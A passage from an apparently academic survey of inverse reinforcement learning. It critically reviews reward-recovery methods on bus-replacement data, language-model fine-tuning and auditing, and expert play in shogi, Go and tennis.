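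| Number of buses | Rust's method | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.12% | – | 119% | 46% |

Rust's method and ML-IRL, a maximum likelihood method, used the true transition probabilities and correctly assumed that the reward was linear in mileage. SAmQ, which groups similar states before solving the decision problem, ran out of memory with 2,500 buses or more. IQ-Learn's error exceeded 100%, which is the error from guessing that every reward is zero. Its Q need not satisfy the Bellman equation, and a reward computed from such a Q means little. Cloning has the same problem because the likelihood does not determine the level of Q.

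GLADIUS beat two methods that had more information, which is surprising. Kang and colleagues explain that the test gives most weight to low mileages, where nearly all the data are, and GLADIUS is very accurate there and less so at high mileages. The anchor may also have helped. In Kang's lecture note, the anchor in the bus problem is replacement, whose cost the researcher supplies, whereas Rust's method has to estimate both costs. The comparison shows that GLADIUS works well on this problem, but it does not show that a neural network is generally better than a correctly specified model.

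A harder version added irrelevant variables to the state. Each takes one of about 20 values at random every period and affects neither costs nor mileage, but the method is not given this information. With 1,000 buses, the error of GLADIUS rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. With 100 variables there are around 10¹³⁰ possible states, far too many for any method that has to list them. SAmQ had errors of 1.79% with two variables and 2.77% with five, and could not handle 20. The errors of IQ-Learn and cloning were all above 100%.

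These results show that GLADIUS can largely ignore a great deal of noise. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform when 100 variables matter, because the true reward here still depends only on mileage and the action.

Pure imitation does not depend on the level of Q, so Kang and colleagues predicted that cloning would imitate better than GLADIUS. They tested this on three small control tasks with a few discrete actions. In a simulated moon landing with ten demonstrations, cloning reached 107.0% of the expert's average score and GLADIUS reached 104.5%. With one demonstration, GLADIUS did better, reaching 107.3% against 103.4% for cloning. Scores varied by ten points or more between episodes, so the evidence that cloning imitates "consistently" better is weak.

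### Confidence intervals for functions of the reward

An estimated reward is of limited use without a measure of its uncertainty. Machine-learning methods make that uncertainty hard to measure because they smooth the data to reduce noise, which introduces bias. As the sample grows, this bias can shrink more slowly than the random error, so an ordinary confidence interval may be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

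van der Laan and colleagues solve this problem for quantities that depend smoothly on the choice probabilities and transition law. One example is the value of a given policy. As they had shown, the log of the choice probabilities can replace the unknown reward when comparing policies in the same environment. Their estimator starts with the value from a flexible first stage and adds two corrections. One uses the leftover one-step errors, as in Adusumilli and Eckardt's approach. The other deals with errors in the choice probabilities, which affect the reward itself.

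Suppose the expert takes an action 40% of the time, but the first stage estimates 50%. The researcher wants the reward of always taking that action for one period, which is log 0.4 = −0.916, but the first stage gives log 0.5 = −0.693. The correction is the average of a term that equals 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for entries where the expert took the action and −1 for the others, so it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Adding it gives an estimate of −0.893, which reduces the error from 0.223 to 0.023. With a first-stage estimate of 45%, the remaining error would be 0.007.

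The first stage need not be very precise, because the remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error or to the product of two first-stage errors. If both first-stage errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories, the remaining bias becomes negligible relative to the random error and the usual 95% interval is valid. In large samples, the estimator also has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions about the reward or the transition law.

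They checked this in simulations with two continuous state variables, four actions, nonlinear random transitions and β at 0.9. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value of the decision maker's new policy after losing one of the four actions. Each design had 300 simulated samples.

| Target | Sample size | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
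| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| One action removed | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| One action removed | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

The correction helped only a little with the fixed policy at the smallest sample size, but it removed most of the bias in the largest samples. The simulations compared the corrected estimator only with its uncorrected version. The first stage also used the correct form for the choice probabilities, which a researcher with real data would not know. The true values in this test use the log choice probabilities as the reward, so the simulations test inference about policies, not the recovery of a decision maker's own reward.

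### What the intervals leave out

Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to two older economic studies. The first, by Gilleskie (1998), concerns employed men with short illnesses, who decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers reconstructed 731 illnesses from a 1987 survey. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, they estimated that preventing patients from seeing a doctor in the first three days would reduce the discounted number of visits by 0.225 per illness, with a 95% interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The estimate hardly changes with a discount factor of 0.90 or 0.99.

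They also estimate that the restriction raises the value of the patients' policy by 0.379 units, but this figure leaves out the choice shocks, such as unusually bad symptoms that send a patient to the doctor on the first day. When the shocks are included, someone who chooses optimally cannot gain from losing an option. As with the driver who sometimes takes the slower route, the gain could be real only if early visits were mistakes.

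The rewards themselves are much more sensitive to assumptions. Van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and estimated the reward for staying at home, also without a visit, at the start of an illness:

| Daily discount factor | Reward for staying at home | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.408 | −0.573 to −0.242 |
| 0.90 | 0.176 | −0.077 to 0.429 |
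| 0.95 | 0.459 | 0.148 to 0.769 |
| 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.347 to 1.370 |

A researcher who assumes that patients ignore the future would confidently conclude that they prefer working to staying at home, while one who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would conclude the opposite with equal confidence. Each interval covers only sampling error under one assumed discount factor and one anchor, so a larger survey would narrow all four intervals without showing which is relevant.

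### Learning a transition model anyway

Zeng and colleagues, whose single-loop algorithm needs a simulator, proposed a version for logged data in 2023. It first learns a model of the transitions from the log and then uses that model as the simulator. The policy may then exploit the model's mistakes. If the log has few entries from some region, the model may wrongly predict that a robot can move through it very fast, and planning will then send the robot straight there. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model's prediction of the next state is uncertain, which keeps the planned policy near states that the log covers well.

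The penalty makes planning safer but makes the estimated reward harder to interpret. Suppose the expert avoids a region because being there lowers the reward by 3 units. If the model's predictions are uncertain in that region and the penalty there is 2 units, an estimated reduction of 1 unit is enough to explain the expert's behaviour. The researcher would then understate the expert's dislike of the region by 2 units.

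Kang and colleagues criticise the method for needing a transition model and note that its proof of convergence to the best solution covers only linear rewards. Their experiments do not establish how much the model matters, because the ML-IRL column in the bus table reports results for Zeng and colleagues' method with the true transition probabilities instead of learned ones.

A researcher may also need a transition model to predict how behavior will respond to a change. If the government pays patients to stay at home, the transitions stay the same, so the researcher can add the payment to the estimated reward and find the new policy from the same log. But if a new drug shortens illnesses, the logged transitions are out of date, and a researcher who estimated the reward without a model has to build one to predict the new policy.

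### Actions the expert hardly ever takes

Every method here needs data coverage, meaning that the log contains enough examples of each relevant action in each relevant kind of state. Under the softmax rule every action has a positive probability, so a long enough log will contain them all. But if an action's value is far below that of the best action, its probability may be so small that the log would have to be very long.

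Suppose an expert never takes some action in 1,000 visits to a state. Any probability up to about 0.3% is reasonably consistent with this record. If σ is 1, the action's value Q(s,a) is then at least 5.8 units below V(s), since log 0.003 is −5.8, but it could be 10 or 100 units below. If the expert takes the action once in 1,000 visits on average, estimating its value to within about 0.1 units requires about 100 examples, or about 100,000 visits.

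Even if the researcher knew the exact probability, the log might not be enough to recover the reward. The reward is Q minus the discounted value of the next state, and the log records what follows an action only when someone takes it. A doctor may avoid a drug because it is unpleasant for the patient now or because it tends to cause complications later. If almost no patients in the log took the drug, there is little evidence about the complications, and the researcher cannot tell from the log which reason explains the doctor's choice.

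Software will still produce an estimate in such cases. In a test with 1,000 buses, Kang and colleagues counted 7,994 decisions to keep the engine at mileage 1, one at mileage 8 and none at 9 or 10. GLADIUS estimated rewards of −8.50 and −9.36 for keeping it at mileages 9 and 10, where the true values were −9 and −10. These estimates come from how the network happened to extrapolate from lower mileages. Rust's method was off by only 1.2% at both mileages because it correctly assumed a linear cost. Neither method could have detected a jump in cost at mileage 9.

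Van der Laan and colleagues make the requirement explicit by assuming that every action has at least some fixed positive probability in every state. The requirement matters because their corrections give rare actions large weights. To evaluate a policy that always takes an action the expert takes 1% of the time, the researcher has to give each example of that action a weight of 100, so a few log entries can determine the estimate.

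The second application, from Hotz and Miller's 1993 study of contraception, has a gap of this kind. In data on 2,104 American couples, removing the option of sterilisation changes the estimated discounted number of births by −0.004, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011, again at a discount factor of 0.95. In the model, most couples who would have chosen sterilisation switch to temporary contraception. But couples who were sterilised leave the data, so there is no record of what they would have done in later years had they remained fertile. The estimate assumes they would have behaved like other couples with the same recorded ages, education and children.

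### Recorded outcomes stand in for beliefs

A model-free estimator does not estimate the transition law, but it still assumes rational expectations, because the one-step error uses recorded outcomes in place of the expert's expectations. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption.

In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability. Suppose the action's reward is unknown and an overconfident expert believes that the good state follows 80% of the time. The expert values the future at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, while the log implies 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A researcher who uses the log will therefore overestimate the action's reward by 2.7. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

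With an explicit transition model, the researcher could at least replace the estimated probabilities with beliefs that the expert reported in a survey. A model-free method has no transition probabilities to replace, so the researcher would have to reweight the recorded outcomes to match the expert's beliefs. The simulated tests above cannot show how serious the problem is, because their decision makers always know the true transition probabilities.

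## Language models trained on written demonstrations

In text generation, the researcher knows the transition law exactly, which removes one difficulty of logged data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token appended, so transitions are deterministic. The process stops when the model chooses an end-of-answer token, and researchers usually set β to 1.

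Developers often take a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with good answers. This supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the text before it. It is behavioural cloning, and as with a cloned robot policy, early mistakes can lead the model to states no expert produced. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

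### Reading a reward from token probabilities

With σ and β both equal to 1 and certain transitions, the value identity becomes

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log probability is therefore its reward plus the change in soft value it brings. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive this relation in *From r to Q* for models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. That training penalises departures from a reference model, so log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) replaces the log probability. They conclude that every language model is optimal for some reward. Finding a reward that explains a model's text is therefore not evidence that anyone was pursuing that reward.

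The relation also leaves V unknown. Suppose people answer "Would you like tea?" with "Yes please", "Yes" or "No". They begin with "Yes" 80% of the time, and then add "please" 75% of the time. "Yes please" takes three tokens, counting the end marker. One explanation is that only the finished answer matters, with a reward of 1.10 for "Yes please" and 0 for the others:

| Token | Probability | Log probability | Reward | V before | V after |
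|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| please | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| end marker | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

In each row, the log probability equals the reward plus V after minus V before. But the probabilities would be the same if people gained 1.10 from writing "please" and nothing from finishing, or if each token's reward were its log probability and V were zero everywhere, as in the trivial estimator. These rewards differ by shaping terms, so we cannot tell from the probabilities which token the reward came from.

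They do determine how complete answers to the same prompt compare in total reward. As in the taxi model, the intermediate V terms cancel, so an answer's log probability is its total reward minus V(prompt), provided V is zero after the end marker.

Under all three rewards, "Yes please" therefore scores higher than "Yes" by log 0.6 − log 0.2 = 1.10. The rewards of answers to different prompts cannot be compared because V(prompt) is unknown.

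Predictions can still depend on where in an answer the reward falls. Suppose a system cuts off every answer after two tokens, and an unfinished answer earns no final reward. Someone who cares only about the finished answer would now add "please" to "Yes" 50% of the time, while someone who likes writing the word would still add it 75% of the time.

A language model also computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat the logits as Q and calculate a reward from them. However, as with cloning on the simulated buses, fitting the recorded choices does not determine the level of Q.

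Li, Xu and colleagues accept that even the expert's exact policy would not reveal the true reward, so they instead bound the error in comparisons between two answers. With σ at 1, the predicted probability of preferring one answer can be wrong by at most half the answer's length times the largest error in any token's log probability. For 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. They report that their rewards can outperform reward models trained on human preferences, but this is evidence about ranking answers, not about recovering the writers' reward.

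### Early experiments

Any policy is optimal for some reward, so searching over unrestricted rewards for the one that best explains the demonstrations gives the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. Improving on fine-tuning requires something else, such as restricting the reward or training the model on text it generates.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both. Its method has the same two levels as the single-loop algorithm that three of its authors, Zeng, Hong and Garcia, developed for robots. It treats a whole answer as one action and penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. In the paper's simplest example, three answers are equally likely at first and the demonstrations contain only the third. Fine-tuning pushes the third answer's probability to 100%. If rewards must lie between zero and twice the weight on the penalty, the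 new method stops at 79%. Without a limit on the reward, it would approach 100% too.

One version trains a separate reward model. Li, Li and colleagues tested it with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, both from the Pythia family, on 10,000 demonstration answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its answers scored higher on average than those from fine-tuning. But one 7-billion-parameter model both selected the demonstrations and scored the results, so the test measures how well each method learned to produce answers which that model scores highly.

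A more informative test used held-out pairs of answers, in which people had preferred one answer and rejected the other. Every method had trained only on preferred answers. The fine-tuned model gave the rejected answers higher probability than the preferred ones, while the reward-based methods did the opposite.

The other version has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of each demonstration relative to an answer that the model generated itself. An earlier method called self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does this too, and is a special case. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks after training on 50,000 examples from the UltraChat dialogue data, using the best setting of each method:

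| | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| Further fine-tuning | 37.27 | – |
| SPIN | 37.35 | 61.02 |
| Reward learning | 37.69 | 61.03 |

The larger model gained about 1.5 points, but SPIN achieved nearly all of that.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For each token in the demonstrations, their method minimises

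−log π(a|s) + λ [ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β V(s′) ]²

The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the value identity, so the penalty favours small rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. Squaring a one-step quantity is safe here because transitions are deterministic.

The Google DeepMind team fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summarisation, mathematics and translation. Task scores were slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the gain in the variety of answers was larger. Training on the demonstrations alone took little extra time, with an update of the smallest T5 model taking 196 milliseconds instead of 189. The team also tried GAIL but found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

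They had no true reward to compare with, so they measured the rank correlation between an answer's total inferred reward and its usual task score. The correlation was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics, and close to zero for ordinary fine-tuning. The summary and translation scores measure overlap with a reference text, so these correlations mainly show that the reward is higher for text resembling the demonstrations. The correlation was weakest in mathematics, where the score depends only on the final number.

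### Training again on the inferred reward

Those experiments used models that are small by current standards. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used four larger models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 100,000 examples and then trained it again on a reward computed from its own token probabilities.

Raw log probabilities made a poor reward. They are never positive, so an additional token can never raise the total, and training favours short answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model trained on them won only 46.4% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the log probabilities of a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning raised this to 62.5%. With this subtraction, win rates across the four models and three sets of prompts were between 55% and 67%, with GPT-4o as the judge.

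The subtraction also changes what the reward measures. The fine-tuned model is already the optimal softmax policy for its own raw log probabilities, so training on them would teach it nothing new. The difference between the two copies' log probabilities rewards whatever the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, and further training pushes the model in the same direction. This can improve the model's answers without revealing what the writers wanted.

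Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is no larger than a multiple of the error in the policy. But the target reward in their proof is the one that minimises a penalty on rewards, regardless of the demonstrations, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method recovers the writers' reward.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a reward that depends on only eight features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's answers, and its output serves as the reward. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 4,000 demonstrations. Fine-tuning alone beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, and adding the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. Fine-tuning and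 then maximising the average of the two ratings instead gave 73.8%. On a Gemma model, the ratings did better than the learned reward, at 75.9% to 61.8%.

Because the features have names, the researchers could see how training exploited the reward. The first classifier gave higher scores to longer answers. When they kept it fixed, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. A reward that has to keep changing, like GAIL's, is more a training signal than an estimate of anyone's preferences. However, a fixed reward without the length feature reached 83.7%, so most of the benefit did not require refitting.

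*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts adversarial IRL to infer a reward for the steps of an expert's written reasoning, instead of training a model to copy them.

### Recovering a trained model's reward

A model trained on a known reward offers a more direct test, because the researcher can compare the inferred reward with the true one. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then inferred a reward from the models' outputs and trained new models on it. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

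| Model | Before | Trained on true reward | Trained on inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The inferred reward worked about as well as the true one, although neither improved the larger model much. But the method learned from pairs of non-toxic and toxic text, so the researchers had already chosen which property it would learn. An auditor who did not know a model's objective could not choose such pairs. The inferred rewards also classified toxic sentences slightly more accurately than the true reward did, so they were not faithful copies, which would have repeated the true reward's mistakes.

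Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training, which gave them 60 different rewards. Eight of them classified sentences similarly well, but some of these mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences. That is unconvincing, because all the rewards came from one model's outputs and differed only in when they were saved.

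In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead use Bayesian IRL to estimate a distribution over rewards. They add data in rounds and treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. They measure the narrowing by summing the log variances of all the reward weights. This sum can fall when the data make a few weights more certain, even if others remain as uncertain as before.

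Finally, they train the original model on the average inferred reward, and report that toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. As with the simulated robots, a different reward could produce similar behaviour in the same setting. A harder test would be to train a different model on each reward, or to use prompts where the two rewards differ.

### Many writers, one reward

The method treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert, but written answers usually come from many people with different aims. The pooled estimate may then match no individual writer's preferences, as with the two kinds of engine manager. If half the writers prefer brief answers and the other half prefer long ones equally strongly, the method infers equal rewards for brief and long answers.

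The opening words of an answer suggest which kind of writer produced it, and a good model adjusts the probabilities of the next words accordingly. A researcher who assumes that all the answers come from a single expert will interpret this adjustment as a difference in value, when it partly reflects the model's estimate of who is writing.

Wiliński and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting separate rewards to answers meant for adults and for children. This works because they know the audience for each answer. Estimating hidden types of writer would require several answers from each writer and a record of who wrote each one.

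In these experiments, the expert is often a language model rather than a person. The demonstrations in *Beyond Imitation* include text generated by language models, and those used by Wiliński and colleagues came entirely from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A reward inferred from model-written answers describes, at best, what those models tend to produce.

Treating each wording as a separate option causes another distortion. Suppose 60% of writers answer "yes" in six equally common wordings, and 40% answer "no" in a single wording. Each "yes" wording has a probability of 10%, so the log probability of the "no" answer is 1.39 higher than that of any "yes" wording. Training a model to maximise this reward would teach it to give the minority's answer. The assumption of independent shocks fits badly for wordings of the same answer, as it did for routes that share most of their length.

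## Shogi, Go and tennis: experts whose reward is known

In shogi (Japanese chess), Go and tennis, the rules define winning, so the researcher does not have to infer what the players want. The researcher can instead use the same equations to estimate how experts judge a position or what they believe about an opponent, and to test whether they choose well.

### Programs that score positions

Board games fit the Markov decision process well. The state is the position on the board, the action is a legal move, and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ends. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, shogi about 10⁷¹ and Go about 10¹⁷¹, too many for a computer to work backwards from the final positions and find the best move in each. Programs therefore often look only a few moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, which approximates the chance of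 winning and is a value function in the terms of the model.

Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, argues that the developers of game-playing programs had arrived at economists' estimation methods. He starts with an exception, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features such as the pieces remaining and the protection of the king. Chess experts and IBM's engineers set its 8,150 weights by hand, adjusting them until the program played well enough. Igami calls Deep Blue a "calibrated" value function because nobody estimated the weights statistically.

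This approach failed in shogi, where players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In 2005 Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, began writing a shogi program called Bonanza in his spare time. Its evaluation function had 50 million weights, so Hoki fitted them to about 50,000 official games between professionals. For each trial set of weights, the program searched several moves ahead, assuming the opponent used the same evaluation function. It then used a logit model to compare the results with the professionals' moves, and adjusted the weights to make those moves more probable.

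Igami points out that the nested fixed point algorithm has the same structure, with an outer search over parameters and an inner decision problem. He writes that "Bonanza is to Akira Watanabe what Rust (1987) is to Harold Zurcher". Watanabe was the shogi champion who beat Bonanza in 2007. The comparison is a little loose, since Hoki's data came from professionals in general rather than Watanabe alone.

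### What Bonanza's weights measure

More importantly, Rust's parameters describe the monthly reward, and the soft Bellman equation then determines the value of every state. Hoki's weights instead describe the value function itself, while the reward comes from the rules. That value function does not have to satisfy a Bellman equation. Bonanza can therefore score a position at 0.6 for one player even if best play from there leads only to positions that it scores at 0.4 for the same player. Such a function could not be a solution in Rust's method.

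The two methods also treat future choices differently. The logit allows for an unexplained element in the current move, but the search assumes that both players choose the best move from then on. The action-based model of taxi drivers made the same assumption. In Rust's model, by contrast, the value of a state includes future choice shocks.

If Bonanza's function were exactly right, it would depend only on the rules of shogi and not on who had played the recorded games. But when Hoki added games that amateurs had played online, the program got weaker. The weights are therefore best read as a summary of how professionals appear to judge positions. Even this reading needs care, because 50,000 games of about 100 moves supply only 5 million choices, a tenth of the number of weights. The restrictions Hoki added to make the fitting stable must have determined part of the result.

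### AlphaGo's two networks

Go players find it hard to explain what makes a position good, and programmers had failed to write a useful evaluation function. To build AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, Google DeepMind began instead by training a neural network to predict players' moves, using 160,000 online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network gives a probability for each legal move. It correctly predicted 55.7% of moves in games outside the training data, compared with 27% for a simple logit. The player's move was among the network's top five almost 90% of the time.

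Igami identifies this network with the first step of Hotz and Miller's estimator. That step needs a flexible method, such as this network, because a rigid formula for the policy could contradict the optimal behaviour that the model assumes. On its own, the network is behavioural cloning. It becomes the first step of a structural estimator only if a second step uses its probabilities to work out values.

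AlphaGo's second network does estimate values. The developers took 30 million positions, each from a different simulated game, and trained the network to predict the game's winner from the position. Igami considers this equivalent to the forward simulation of Hotz, Miller, Sanders and Smith.

But the policies are different. Forward simulation requires the experts' own choice probabilities, because it estimates what a position is worth to someone who will keep playing as the experts do. In his introduction, Igami describes the simulated games as self-play by the network trained on human moves, but in his detailed account he states that the developers first improved that network through reinforcement learning and then simulated games with the improved version.

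Suppose a position is promising only for a player who can find a difficult sequence of moves. Human experts might win from it 45% of the time and the improved program 70%. AlphaGo's second network would learn the 70%, which is more useful for winning but doesn't explain why humans avoid the position. Igami compares the improved policy to a counterfactual in which the top players had longer careers and more experience. Under this comparison, the second network estimates values in that counterfactual.

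AlphaGo's developers also did not need the economists' final step, which chooses reward parameters so that the simulated values explain the recorded choices. Igami's phrase "mathematically equivalent" is therefore too strong for the whole procedure, although the parts are closely related. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all, so it had no expert's behaviour to explain.

Igami acknowledges that these programs are incomplete models of people. They pool players with different styles and strengths, leave out time limits, and assume that each player faces a copy of himself. They also treat every legal move as an option the player considered, while human experts consider only a few moves in each position. A researcher who mistakes an overlooked move for a rejected one will underestimate how highly the player would have valued it.

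### Where to serve

Tennis allows a more direct study of particular experts, because the same two players meet many times. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rust and colleagues (2024) asked whether leading professionals choose their serve directions well. Their data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record matches shot by shot, and cover 3,587 matches from 1970 to 2018, with 548,302 serves. Most of the analysis concerns ten pairings among six men who had each been ranked first in the world, such as Roger Federer serving to Novak Djokovic on hard courts. A pairing typically has 100 to 200 service games.

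One player serves throughout a service game, and the first player with at least four points and a lead of two wins it. If the first serve of a point misses, the server gets a second. In the model, the server's action is to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Each of the 298 states specifies the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the previous two first serves. Anderson and colleagues include these past directions to capture what they call muscle memory, since repeating a serve may make it more accurate or easier for the receiver to return.

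The transition law needs two probabilities for each state and direction, the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that the server then wins the rally. If W is the probability of winning the game, a first serve in a given direction is worth

W = p(in) · [ p(win) · W(point won) + (1 − p(win)) · W(point lost) ] + (1 − p(in)) · W(second serve)

On a second serve, a miss loses the point. This is Bellman's equation with a known reward and no discounting.

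The receiver also makes choices, which the data do not record. Anderson and colleagues handle this by treating the outcome probabilities as fixed, which is reasonable if the receiver cannot detect a brief change in the server's pattern. They could not reject the hypothesis that these probabilities stayed the same over the years for any of the ten pairings.

### Testing for equal chances of winning

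Game theory predicts that a tennis server who mixes directions in equilibrium has the same chance of winning the point with each direction. If serving left worked better, he would serve left more often, and the receiver would come to expect it until the advantage disappeared. Walker and Wooders (2001) tested this with 40 groups of points from major tournaments and could not reject the hypothesis that the chances were equal. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fitted the theory closely.

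Anderson and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They reject the hypothesis of equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings. In a cautious test that compares the chances of winning the whole game at six scores, they reject equality for six pairings. Testing whole games helps because small advantages accumulate. Raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

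The strong rejections depend on including muscle memory in the model, however. Without it, Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances of winning the point for only two pairings. They think earlier studies missed the differences because those studies left it out. Yet in their own tests, past serves clearly affect where the server aims next but have little effect on what happens to the serve. For eight of the ten pairings, they cannot reject that muscle memory has no effect on outcomes. They suggest that receivers may adjust and cancel the effect. That is possible, but the evidence of unequal chances then comes largely from effects on outcomes that are hard to detect.

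### How much better could they serve?

Anderson and colleagues next used dynamic programming to find the best serve in every state, holding the estimated outcome probabilities fixed. The table gives the percentage of service games won for five of the pairings:

| Server and receiver | Recorded | Model with actual serves | Model with best serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.0% | 81.8% | 87.7% |
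| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5% | 86.6% | 94.9% |

The recommended strategies are simple. For example, Djokovic should generally aim his first serve to Nadal's backhand, on Nadal's right, but only 43% of those serves go there in the full records. Anderson and colleagues do not advise following such a strategy for long, because the receiver would learn to expect it. They also calculated less predictable strategies that still raise the estimated chance of winning.

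These estimated gains are probably too large even if the receiver never adapts. They are calculated for the direction with the highest estimated chance of winning, which may be highest by luck. Suppose a server wins 65% of points whichever way he serves, and the estimate for each direction has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of three such estimates will be about 4.2 percentage points too high on average. Serving that way at every point would appear to raise the chance of winning the game from 83% to 89%, even though the true gain is zero.

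Anderson and colleagues recognise this danger and test their strategies on 500 random sets of outcome probabilities. But they centre these sets on the original estimates, so a direction that did well by chance in the data keeps its advantage in the test. Choosing the strategy using half the matches and evaluating it on the other half would be a better check.

A related problem is that the server sees things the data omit, such as where the receiver is standing. Suppose a serve at the body wins 75% of points when the receiver stands wide and 55% otherwise, and the server uses it only in the first case. The data would show a 75% success rate for body serves, but a server who always aimed at the body would win less often. A referee raised a similar objection about lasting private information, such as a player's health. Anderson and colleagues replied that their strategies would still raise the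 chance of winning on average. Their reply assumes that a serve direction would succeed as often when the server rejected it as when he chose it.

They accept that only a field experiment could show whether the strategies work. Until one is run, the study is good evidence that optimal play can be tested when the reward is known, but weaker evidence that the world's best servers are needlessly losing so many games.

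### From unequal chances to distorted beliefs

To explain why servers might choose badly, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models with Gumbel choice shocks. In the first, the server plans to win the whole game, in the second only the current point, and in the third only the current serve, ignoring the possibility of a second serve. In each model, they replaced the actual outcome probabilities with the server's subjective ones, which have 32 parameters. They chose these parameters to make the recorded serves look like good decisions.

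The estimated shocks are tiny, with a scale σ of 0.0044 in the point-by-point model of Federer serving to Djokovic. If Federer believed that one direction won one percentage point more often than another, he would choose it about ten times as often. The model can therefore explain his regular use of different directions only if he believes they are almost equally good.

Under the whole-game model, these beliefs are also too pessimistic. They imply that Murray wins 58% of his service games against Djokovic, but the records show that he won 72%. The point-by-point model avoids most of this pessimism. Anderson and colleagues describe it as the best-fitting model in most cases, though it fits best for only four of the ten pairings.

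Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost games mainly to inaccurate beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, not to an inability to optimise. Short-sighted planning does not explain the losses, because a server with accurate beliefs who planned only for the current point would win nearly as often as one who planned for the whole game. The difference is at most one percentage point in any of the ten pairings.

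This rules out one kind of planning error, but others remain. A server might know the correct probabilities and still choose out of habit. He might also want something besides winning the current game, such as saving energy or keeping the receiver guessing for the rest of the match. The model doesn't include these explanations, so it attributes their effects to the server's beliefs.

### Three explanations for a cautious serve

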